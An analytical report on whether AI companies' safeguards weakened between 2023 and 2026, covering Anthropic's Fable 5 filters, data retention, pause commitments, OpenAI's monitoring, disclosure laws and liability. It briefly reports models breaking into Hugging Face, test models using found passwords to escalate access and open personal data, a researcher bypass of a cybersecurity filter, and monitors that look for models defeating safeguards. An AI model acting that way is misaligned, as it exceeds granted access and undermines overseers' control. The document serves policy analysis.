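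The Ford memo also shows the risk of reading a genuine document without knowing its purpose. Meta makes a similar argument about its 10.1% estimate. Stone called the figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said that staff had produced it to justify spending on safety, but he did not give the corrected number. Some of the documents support his claim that Meta is trying to improve. Managers congratulated staff for reducing scams, and executives planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

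The evidence is also biased in the other direction. If Viscusi is right about juries, companies have a reason to keep estimates of harm out of their files, so even a complete archive would understate how much managers knew. Leaks can correct this only if someone wrote the estimate down. Meta's staff did so despite the legal risk, which may make the company both more candid and more exposed than most.

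Comparing companies in the same business avoids some of these problems. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it said it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta's staff concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Both companies earn most of their revenue from advertising, so commercial pressure alone doesn't explain why only Google had adopted universal verification. Google may have had lower costs, fewer fraudulent customers to lose, or managers who gave more weight to users' losses. The leaked documents come only from Meta, which limits the comparison.

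The evidence from AI developers has a different weakness. OpenAI chose to publish its account of GPT-4o after millions of people had seen the mistake, and Anthropic produced its revenue estimates to win a lawsuit. Neither shows what managers weigh when they decide in a budget meeting whether to keep a classifier that users dislike. To learn that, an outsider would need the internal documents on the safeguards managers kept as well as those they cut, including decisions that never led to a complaint.

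## Whether AI companies' safeguards have weakened, 2023 to 2026

AI companies rarely publish their discussions of a safeguard's costs and benefits, but they announce many of the resulting changes. Between 2023 and late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI loosened some filters and promises and tightened others. Counting the changes in each direction doesn't show whether protection fell, because a company can loosen a filter by making it more accurate and can tighten one without preventing more harm.

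### A test for each change

A company that announces 85% fewer false positives could have changed its filter in very different ways. The table shows some of these changes for the hypothetical service used earlier, which handles 10 million exchanges a day, 10 of them harmful. Before any change, its filter blocks 0.4% of the harmless exchanges and catches 95% of the harmful ones.

| Change | Harmless exchanges blocked a day | Harmful exchanges missed a day |
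|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 0.5 |
| Block only when the filter is more certain | 6,000 | 1 |
| Train a more accurate filter | 6,000 | 0.5 |
| Allow a topic that the filter used to block | 6,000 | 0.5, plus any harm from that topic |

Neither users nor sales staff can tell these changes apart. But if the company simply blocks less often, twice as many harmful exchanges get through. Staff would not see this in the company's ordinary records, because an exchange that the filter misses looks like any other. They could find out by running the old and new filters on harmful test requests. With about 430 requests for each version, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 95% to 90%.

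A company can also cut its own costs by passing them to someone else. For example, it needs fewer reviewers if customers take over reviewing alerts.

The reason for a change also matters, because erosion means a weakening with no finding that the risk has fallen. Dates can help show whether a company loosened a filter after new tests of the danger, or after a month of complaints or a rival's launch. Complaints are evidence too, since a student who can't get help with biology homework has found a real mistake in the filter. But nobody complains about the harm that a filter misses, so a company that responds to complaints needs to measure that harm separately before it changes anything.

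### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 several times within six months of its launch, and published more about the effect on users than about the effect on protection.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Cost, as Anthropic announced it | Protection, as Anthropic announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Broad filters at launch | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a public bounty |
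| June 9 | 30-day data retention for businesses | In words | In words |
| June 10 | Hidden limits on AI development become visible | Warning of more false positives | In words |
| July 1 | Stricter cybersecurity filter | Warning of more false positives | One known bypass blocked in over 99% of cases |
| August 7 | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | In words |
| September 1 | Narrower cybersecurity filter | About 60% fewer interventions per session | Full marks on a test of harmful requests |
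| September 1 | Monitoring in customers' own clouds, with a temporary exemption | In words | In words |

Anthropic tightened its safeguards when it released Fable 5. It noted that Opus 4.6, an older model, had no filter that blocked cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's biology filters had covered only a narrow set of questions about weapons, and it expanded them to cover nearly all of biology. In one test supporting this change, its new models were better than programs built for work on proteins at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. Both gene therapists and someone designing a dangerous virus would need that skill.

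Anthropic deliberately used a crude biology filter and accepted many false positives. The company explained in August that a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The rush to release the model made this filter stricter, although commercial pressure is usually blamed for loose safeguards.

On the benefit side, outside testers found no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress toward one in a brief trial. The burden fell more heavily on scientists, who saw much higher rates than Anthropic's average of under 5%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from independent testers. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Vals AI found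 that it refused nearly every question on biology and cybersecurity. When Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%. These rates don't contradict Anthropic's, because testers ask far more science questions than most users do.

### Hidden limits become visible

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic had disclosed its hidden limits on work to develop advanced language models only in a 319-page safety document. The day after the launch, following the protests, Anthropic promised to show users every fallback and give developers a reason for each refusal, but it kept the limits.

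*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible filter for weak points, so it has to be more robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden filter more narrowly, release it sooner and make very few mistakes with it.

Complaints clearly drove this change, but they did not make the filter looser. If Anthropic's warning was right, harmless requests triggered it more often afterwards. The change did let users see when the filter had affected their answers. Someone who gets a worse answer without knowing why can't report a false positive, so a company's records can understate how much a hidden safeguard worsens answers to harmless requests.

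The restriction is also a poor test of Anthropic's commitment to safety. The company defended it partly on national security grounds and partly by citing its terms, which forbid customers to build competing AI systems with Claude. A rule that protects a company from competitors may survive for commercial reasons, so its survival is weak evidence that the company would keep safeguards that only cost money.

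### A stricter filter after a government order

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's filter and make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 for everyone until July 1.

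Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a stricter classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

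By Anthropic's account, the stricter filter prevented almost no additional harm and annoyed more programmers. People who expect precautions to accumulate would predict that a company responds this way to a public scare. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass, but it named the models it had compared, so others could repeat the test.

### The biology filter in August

The August update to the biology filter was the largest loosening of any Fable 5 safeguard. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users could then ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology without being switched to Opus 5. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

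A filter that blocks almost every biology question can't miss much, so narrowing it can hardly increase protection and could reduce it. Anthropic measured a reduction in fallbacks of about 85%. It wrote only that it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful requests and risky research, and it gave no catch rate for either version.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, and calls this zone a safety margin. When it explained its cybersecurity filter, the company said the margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only the harmless material in the margin. If the biology filter works the same way, a thinner margin gives less protection against jailbreaks. Rasmussen expected people under cost pressure to use up such margins gradually and without noticing.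 Anthropic, however, had announced at launch that it wanted to narrow this one, and it published a diagram of the change when it did.

In August, Anthropic described the 85% as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, it wrote that the safeguards fired 85% less often for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both statements can be true if nearly all the earlier fallbacks involved elementary questions, or if fallbacks on more advanced questions fell by a similar amount. The second possibility would be more worrying. A table of fallbacks by type of request would show which explanation is correct.

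When Anthropic announced the August update, it wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was unavailable elsewhere. It had not found that the risk had fallen, so its case for the change depends entirely on better accuracy. It published a number for only one of the two components of accuracy.

### The cybersecurity filter in September

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, had about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic also described this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop came from a policy change. The company now allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which it had deliberately blocked in June. This would have reduced interventions even if the classifier had not become more accurate.

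Anthropic reasoned that defenders usually have the source code, whereas attackers often have only the compiled program that users run. It continued to block requests to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs or to write exploits, the code that turns a vulnerability into an attack.

Test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) suggest that it was sensible to let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities but not exploit them. The company tested Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.1 found a way to crash the target software, or do something worse, in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5, which already let the public search source code for vulnerabilities. So the new permission gave users little that they could not get before. The models differed much more at exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of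 trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Fable 5.1's filter still blocked that kind of work.

Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's filter caught all the harmful requests in its test and blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's had, though still more than Opus 5's. But the filter could offer slightly less protection than before and still get a perfect score. The test also can't show whether Anthropic now permits too much, because the company decides which requests count as harmful.

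Customers' complaints were clearly part of the reason for the change. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. The article presented the whole release as an effort to keep customers. Still, a company can respond to commercial pressure by improving a filter, and there is some evidence that Anthropic did.

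### Data retention and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time will miss some attacks. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a request, hoping that one works, or divide a hacking operation among several accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives this as the reason the company introduced its 30-day retention rule on June 9. Only a small group of approved staff could read flagged conversations, and a log recorded each time they did.

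The rule made no noticeable difference to consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. It affected businesses that had negotiated "zero data retention", under which Anthropic stores nothing. Forrester pointed out that using the new models voided those agreements for that traffic and that businesses could not opt out. Banks, hospitals and law firms often work under rules about who may see their records, so many found the models difficult to use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known independent test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic would have kept a copy of its secret questions.

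On September 1, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it describes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen passwords or attempts to develop biological weapons. The systems send alerts to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, so no Anthropic employee has to look at the records.

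Customers had pushed for the change, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic consulted more than 100 of them, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that these were large buyers who had chosen to take part, so they may not represent the market. Competition may also have played a part, since The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

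The new system shifts costs to customers more than it removes them. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers who store the records pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers, and their staff review the alerts. Many customers wanted that arrangement. When the plan leaked, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) stressed that a copy of the data still has to exist somewhere.

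How sending alerts to the customer affects protection depends on who is misusing the model. If a criminal has stolen an employee's password, the customer's security team has a strong reason to act on the alert and probably knows more about the account than Anthropic does. If the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, the alert goes to the same people who are misusing the model. An attack spread across several companies may also be harder to recognize when each company reviews only its own alerts.

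The temporary exemption is easier to judge because, by Anthropic's own reasoning, it lowered protection. It let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready. In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that analyzing each exchange separately and then discarding it is "not sufficient" against the most sophisticated misuse. The company did not claim that the danger had fallen, and it reported "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse over the previous few months.

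*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that business customers could now keep requests and answers on their own servers. If the exemption ended then, it lasted about 12 weeks. The original rule had applied for only about nine weeks of use, because Fable 5 was unavailable for much of June. The added risk during the exemption may have been small, because classifiers still checked each exchange and large, identifiable companies are not the most likely attackers. Even so, this is the clearest case in the Fable 5 record of a company suspending a safeguard because customers disliked it.

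### Promises about when to stop

Changes to frontier safety frameworks are harder to measure than changes to filters, because they affect what a company will do in a situation that may not arise for years.

OpenAI's 2025 revision added the clause about rivals' releases described earlier. The clause allows OpenAI to loosen its filters later in response to what competitors do, even without evidence that models have become safer. Adopting the clause did not itself loosen any filter, and when OpenAI found in August 2026 that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, it slowed down instead of relying on the clause.

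Anthropic's February 2026 revision gave up more, because it "dialed back" the company's promise to pause (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that careless developers would set the pace if a careful one stopped. That reason is about competition and would apply equally well if the models had become more dangerous.

Defenders of the revision can reply that Anthropic replaced a promise it might not have kept with documents that outsiders can check, including regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure protects nobody and may falsely reassure people. *AI Safety Promises Are Changing Here’s How to Protect Your Organization*, by the consultancy Quantilus, concludes that "voluntary guardrails are editable" and advises business customers to treat safety commitments like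 versioned software and rely on evidence they can audit.

A harsher objection is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic gave up the promise as that time approached. Even a promise that a company might break has some value, because breaking it publicly is embarrassing. Without one, the company can continue without having to explain why it didn't pause.

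The events of August 2026 offer a rough comparison between a company with a written commitment to pause and one without. OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development when a model became Critical (Fortune, 2026), and the company did pause some of its work. Anthropic, which no longer had such a commitment, said its guardrails already prevented the kind of behavior that might call for a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). This fits the idea that written commitments affect what companies do. But OpenAI had also just had the more serious incident, and at the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, though no commitment required it.

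OpenAI then began to rewrite its own framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that the company had mostly drafted in 2023. A company that revises a limit when its models are this close knows far more about the danger than it did three years earlier, but it also knows exactly which product the limit will delay. The main argument for setting limits in advance is that doing so avoids this situation. OpenAI said that the new version would combine safeguards for training and for released models, which would make it stricter in that respect. Whether it is stricter overall will depend on where OpenAI sets the new thresholds and whether it keeps the clause about rivals.

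### Safeguards that companies added

Companies also tightened safeguards at considerable cost, sometimes without visible harm to prompt them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but could no longer rule this out.

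OpenAI did tighten its safeguards after an incident, when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. On August 7, it said it would slow the development of Astra, which had not been involved in the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a leading AI developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of its hacking skills. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, described earlier, was part of the same effort.

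OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its announcement lists the Hugging Face break-in first among the reasons for acting, followed by the evidence about Astra. Both probably mattered, because the evidence about Astra would have triggered the framework even without the break-in, and the break-in gave executives a concrete example of what could go wrong.

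OpenAI also greatly expanded its monitoring. Before the incident, it had focused on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it monitored every use of tools. Detectors inside the model check each word fragment it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing. OpenAI said the monitoring overhead was roughly 20% of the computing being monitored.

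The January 2026 version of Anthropic's classifiers adds about 1% to computing, but comparing this with OpenAI's 20% is unfair. Anthropic's classifiers filter customers' exchanges, whereas OpenAI's investigators have to follow long sequences of actions and look for signs that a model is trying to defeat its safeguards. The 20% also applies only to the monitored work, so monitoring adds less than that to OpenAI's total computing. If the monitored work took up a quarter of the total, for example, monitoring would add 5%.

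OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the computing overhead of its safety monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI therefore pays for the overhead itself, whereas Anthropic's customers pay the storage costs under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers have no reason to complain about monitoring they neither see nor pay for, but OpenAI's research teams may want to cut it because they could use the computing for their own experiments.

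By August 18, the two-week pause was over and some research had resumed under the new controls. A significant number of Astra projects were still waiting for more secure systems, and OpenAI gave priority to safety research when it moved projects to them. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. By December, OpenAI had released Astra, with monitoring of the tools it uses for customers, so at least the work needed to finish and test that model had resumed. The release doesn't show whether the largest run had restarted, since OpenAI could have finished Astra without it.

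### Erosion, accumulation or better engineering

The record is mixed and does not show a steady weakening of safeguards. Filters covered more dangerous subjects at the end of 2026 than at the beginning, and both companies accepted delays that competitors and customers could see. Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025 without waiting for an accident.

Better engineering explains much of the change in the filters. Anthropic's classifiers now need far less computing power to run. After the September cybersecurity update, the filter made fewer mistakes and still caught the harmful requests in the company's test. The biology update may have been just as good, but outsiders can't check that without knowing what share of harmful requests the filter caught.

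AI companies became more cautious after public scares, but only briefly. In July, after one such scare, Anthropic blocked a technique that it considered harmless. Within about two months, the company released a cybersecurity filter that intervened much less often. This fits the earlier prediction that an AI company's caution after an incident fades as customers complain.

The word "erosion" describes the changes in companies' promises better than the changes in their filters. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, and suspended data retention for some customers, without finding that the risk had fallen. In both cases, the drawback of keeping the safeguard was easy to identify (a competitor's lead, or a bank that would not sign), while the benefit was protection against something that might never happen. These are only two cases, and the data retention exemption was temporary.

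Protection can also weaken when nobody changes a safeguard. Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 98.0% of the Firefox trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5, released less than three months earlier. It was also more capable in biology, but Anthropic released it with the same biological safeguards because it judged the model had not reached the next threshold. If a new model is twice as useful to an attacker and the filter still misses 5% of harmful requests, the expected harm from those misses doubles. Companies therefore have to improve their safeguards continually to keep risk from rising, and a list of announced changes will not show whether they have done so.

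To judge the filters properly, outsiders would need to know what share of the same set of harmful requests each version caught. They would also need counts of fallbacks by subject, all in the same unit. For data retention, the most useful figures would be how many customers received the exemption and how many attacks Anthropic had discovered only through stored data. If there were no such attacks, suspending the rule reduced safety very little.

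OpenAI's monitoring will provide a clearer test over the next few years, because the company published a starting figure for the overhead, 20%. Engineers will almost certainly try to reduce it. If they build monitors that watch the same work and catch as much with less overhead, the engineering view will have another good example. If the overhead falls because OpenAI monitors fewer runs after a year with few incidents, the safeguard will have weakened. The overhead figure alone won't show which of these happened.

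## Whether regulation, disclosure and liability correct the accounts

Companies have little reason to record harm to strangers, so regulators estimate it, legislatures require companies to disclose it, and courts can make companies pay for it. Environmental and workplace regulators have made such estimates for decades, but most rules for AI are less than two years old.

### How accurate regulators' estimates are

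Before a US agency adopts a major rule, its economists usually estimate what the rule will cost and what it will achieve. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predicted and actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The predicted total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6.

Agencies often overestimated a rule's total cost because the rule achieved less than they expected. Suppose an agency predicts that 100 factories will each spend $1 million on ventilation, preventing 50 deaths. If 40 of the factories would have installed it anyway, the rule costs $60 million instead of $100 million, but it also prevents only 30 deaths. The cost per death prevented is still $2 million. Harrington and colleagues trace such errors to the difficulty of predicting what companies would have done without a rule, and to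 companies that don't fully comply. So a rule that cost less than predicted wasn't necessarily a better bargain than the agency thought.

At least for rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the federal workplace safety regulator, agencies underestimated the cost of removing each unit of pollution or danger about as often as they overestimated it. But they consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, largely because companies found cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen.

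Agency procedures also push cost estimates upward. Some laws encourage agencies to report the maximum cost instead of the average, and agencies sometimes relax a rule after estimating its cost. Overestimates are also less likely to be corrected, because companies object when they think an estimate is too low but have no reason to speak up when they think it is too high.

In each of ten surveys of studies comparing the predicted and actual costs of regulations, most of the predictions were too high, although the surveys mix different industries, regulators and countries. Legal Planet (2022), discussing the EPA's reappraisal of its rule on mercury from power plants, recommends letting companies choose how to comply, since this generally lowers costs and helps them cope with surprises.

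Agencies overestimate benefits too. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes later reviews by the research group Resources for the Future. Of 22 rules or requirements, regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 by at least 25%, estimated six fairly accurately and underestimated six. Cato concludes that regulators generally make poor estimates. The samples are small and include only rules for which somebody later collected data, so the exact proportions may not hold for other rules.

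These findings suggest that AI developers' early estimates of safeguard costs could also be too high. The computing overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to about 1% within a year. If a law had required every developer to use the 2025 design, most of the higher overhead would have remained. Requiring a certain catch rate instead would have let engineers reduce it.

### The EPA stops valuing cleaner air

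For years, the EPA assigned a dollar value to the deaths and illnesses that its air rules prevented. It stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone on January 12, 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Long-term exposure to these pollutants is linked to asthma, heart and lung disease, and early death. The EPA made the change in its economic analysis of a new rule for stationary combustion turbines, which burn fuel to generate power.

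Under President Biden, the EPA estimated that a proposed rule on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and 290,000 lost workdays by 2032, Newsday reported. The agency put the health benefits at up to $77 for every $1 spent. At $10 million per life, preventing 4,500 deaths would alone be worth $45 billion.

The agency's main argument is that such figures gave the public "a false sense of precision". Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* rejects this argument. It quotes the EPA's claim that the effects have become more uncertain as emissions have fallen. The EPA also argued that, because regulations affect the economy so much, it must be confident in a benefit estimate before using it. Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) reports that the agency plans to resume putting dollar values on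 these benefits once updated models meet "rigorous" standards. A spokesperson told Axios that leaving out a dollar value does not mean ignoring people's health.

Critics told NPR that the change could make it easier to roll back regulations, according to Michigan Public (2026). Gizmodo quoted Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, as calling ignoring health benefits "anathema to the very mission of EPA." EPA head Lee Zeldin responded to the criticism by saying that the agency would still consider lives saved when it set pollution limits. But Health Policy Watch found that the turbine rule contained no analysis of health benefits.

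The EPA is right that a single number can hide a lot of uncertainty, but a range would show that uncertainty better than no estimate at all. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and has health benefits between $40 million and $900 million. The range tells readers that the rule is probably worthwhile but might not be. If they see only the cost, they may treat the benefit as zero. Even without a reliable estimate, the agency could publish a break-even figure. If a life is valued at $10 million, this rule would have to prevent 10 deaths a year to justify its cost, and doctors and economists could argue about whether it would.

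Cost estimates are unreliable too. Agencies got the total cost wrong for at least 18 of the 25 rules that Harrington and colleagues studied. An agency that dropped every figure it lacked confidence in would have to drop many cost estimates as well.

The decision also shows that regulators may not make hidden benefits visible. The EPA had decades of medical research and an established method, but a new administration could still remove the dollar figures from an official analysis. The turbine rule weakened pollution limits, as the critics would expect, but this doesn't prove that the missing figures were the cause. The administration might have chosen the same limits with the figures included.

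### What AI disclosure laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar to SB 53 after amendments that the governor negotiated. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

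| Rule | Main documents | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Safeguard's cost | Safeguard's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Published safety framework and a report on each new model; summaries of risks from internal use, sent to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required | Described in words |
| RAISE Act | Similar published documents | 72 hours | Not required | Described in words |
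| EU code | Safety framework and model report, sent to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not required | Tests of whether safeguards work |

None of the three requires a company to report how much computing a safeguard uses, how much delay it causes or how much it reduces sales. Companies already know most of these figures, but outsiders need them to judge whether a safeguard that a company rejected would have been a small burden or a large one. None requires a company to report how many harmless requests its filters block, either.

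The EU code comes closest to requiring companies to measure the benefit of safety measures. A company that signs it must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, the two inputs to expected loss, although it may express them in words rather than numbers. If its case for releasing a model depends on a safeguard, it must also test how well the safeguard works and how easily people could get around it. The public may see little of this, because the full reports go to the AI Office.

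SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk includes numerical thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company must describe how it assesses such risks and decides whether its safeguards are adequate, but it doesn't have to estimate how much the safeguards reduce the probability of such an incident. Two companies could therefore publish equally detailed frameworks even if one had cut its risk by 90% and the other by 10%.

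The law does make some weakening of safeguards easier to see. If a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could still cite competition as the justification. It could also keep its most demanding promises in a separate voluntary policy, which this requirement might not cover.

Near misses are the most useful evidence these laws could reveal, but SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers cases in which someone dies or is hurt. If nobody is hurt, a company must report a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company may not have to report an agent that breaks out of a test environment by exploiting a careless setting, without deceiving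 anyone. The penalty for each violation is up to $1 million, which is small for a developer that earns billions.

### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law gives companies a stronger reason to disclose danger, because investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus. But the law protects people who buy shares, so harm to other people belongs in a prospectus only if it could also reduce the company's value, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

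Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 90 pages of it, about a third, describe risks. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

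Anthropic also warned that delaying or restricting a model for more testing, or not releasing it, could weaken the company's competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). But in a passage that Mills quotes, it acknowledged that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Investors can't calculate from these warnings which of the two dangers is larger.

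Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also discussed the problems with Fable's data retention in the prospectus. Those problems had a direct commercial cost, so investors would want to know about them. Four weeks after the filing, Anthropic let business customers store the data themselves, but it had announced that plan in September, so the change is poor evidence that preparing to sell shares made the company loosen its safeguards.

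Safety positions can also provoke the government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic listed possible investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavorable visa decisions for its staff, but told investors it expected to continue its political advocacy. In its dispute with Anthropic over military uses, the US government penalized the company for a safeguard, rather than for the kind of dangerous conduct that supporters of regulation usually expect officials to penalize.

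Anthropic updated the prospectus on November 2 with results for the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of computing it rented at short notice and $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Investors can't tell from that explanation how much of the computing ran classifiers and monitors. If it was 1%, the cost was $50 million for the quarter.

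The update added a safety warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Eight days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The public got this news quickly because companies preparing to sell shares have to keep their prospectuses current.

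Anthropic's legal structure may protect its safeguards from investors who think they cost too much. The company states on the cover that an entity run by its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board. Investors who dislike an expensive safeguard can sell their shares, but they can't vote out the people responsible for it. They also couldn't stop the founders from removing a safeguard. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

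Chakravorti argues that AI needs a second prospectus to cover the risks to people other than investors. It would be useful only if someone could check it and punish omissions, as investors can with an ordinary prospectus. The people it is meant for own no shares, so they would need a regulator to do this for them.

### How strict liability would put harm on the books

Liability could correct the accounts without requiring the government to estimate anything, but courts would still need the accident probability that nobody can measure. Most injury claims in the United States depend on negligence, so the victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 judgment, Judge Learned Hand defined negligence using the ordinary break-even test: a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm it would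 cause.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the court doesn't have to decide whether a safeguard was worthwhile. American courts apply this rule mainly to some defective products and to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. If the company expects to pay for all of the harm, it has to treat other people's losses as its own, and its engineers, who know the system best, decide how to reduce them. They also have a reason to look for safeguards that no court would have considered.

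Strict liability would also make it safer for companies to write down the value they place on a life. Mock jurors have punished companies for doing this, but under strict liability victims can win compensation without proving what managers knew. Written estimates would still be risky if a court could add punitive damages.

Strict liability works less well when victims can't collect the full loss or can't show who caused it. The company's break-even risk reduction is then

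*C* ÷ (*t* × min(*L*, *W*)),

where *C* is the yearly cost of the safeguard, *L* is the loss and *W* is what the company could pay before it went bankrupt. The chance that victims can trace the harm to the company is *t*. The table applies this to a safeguard that costs $50 million a year and guards against a $10 billion accident.

| Situation | What the company expects to pay after an accident | Break-even cut in yearly probability |
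|---|---|---|
| It pays for everything | $10 billion | 0.5 points |
| It can pay only $2 billion | $2 billion | 2.5 points |
| Victims trace the harm to it a quarter of the time | $2.5 billion | 2 points |
| Both problems apply | $0.5 billion | 10 points |

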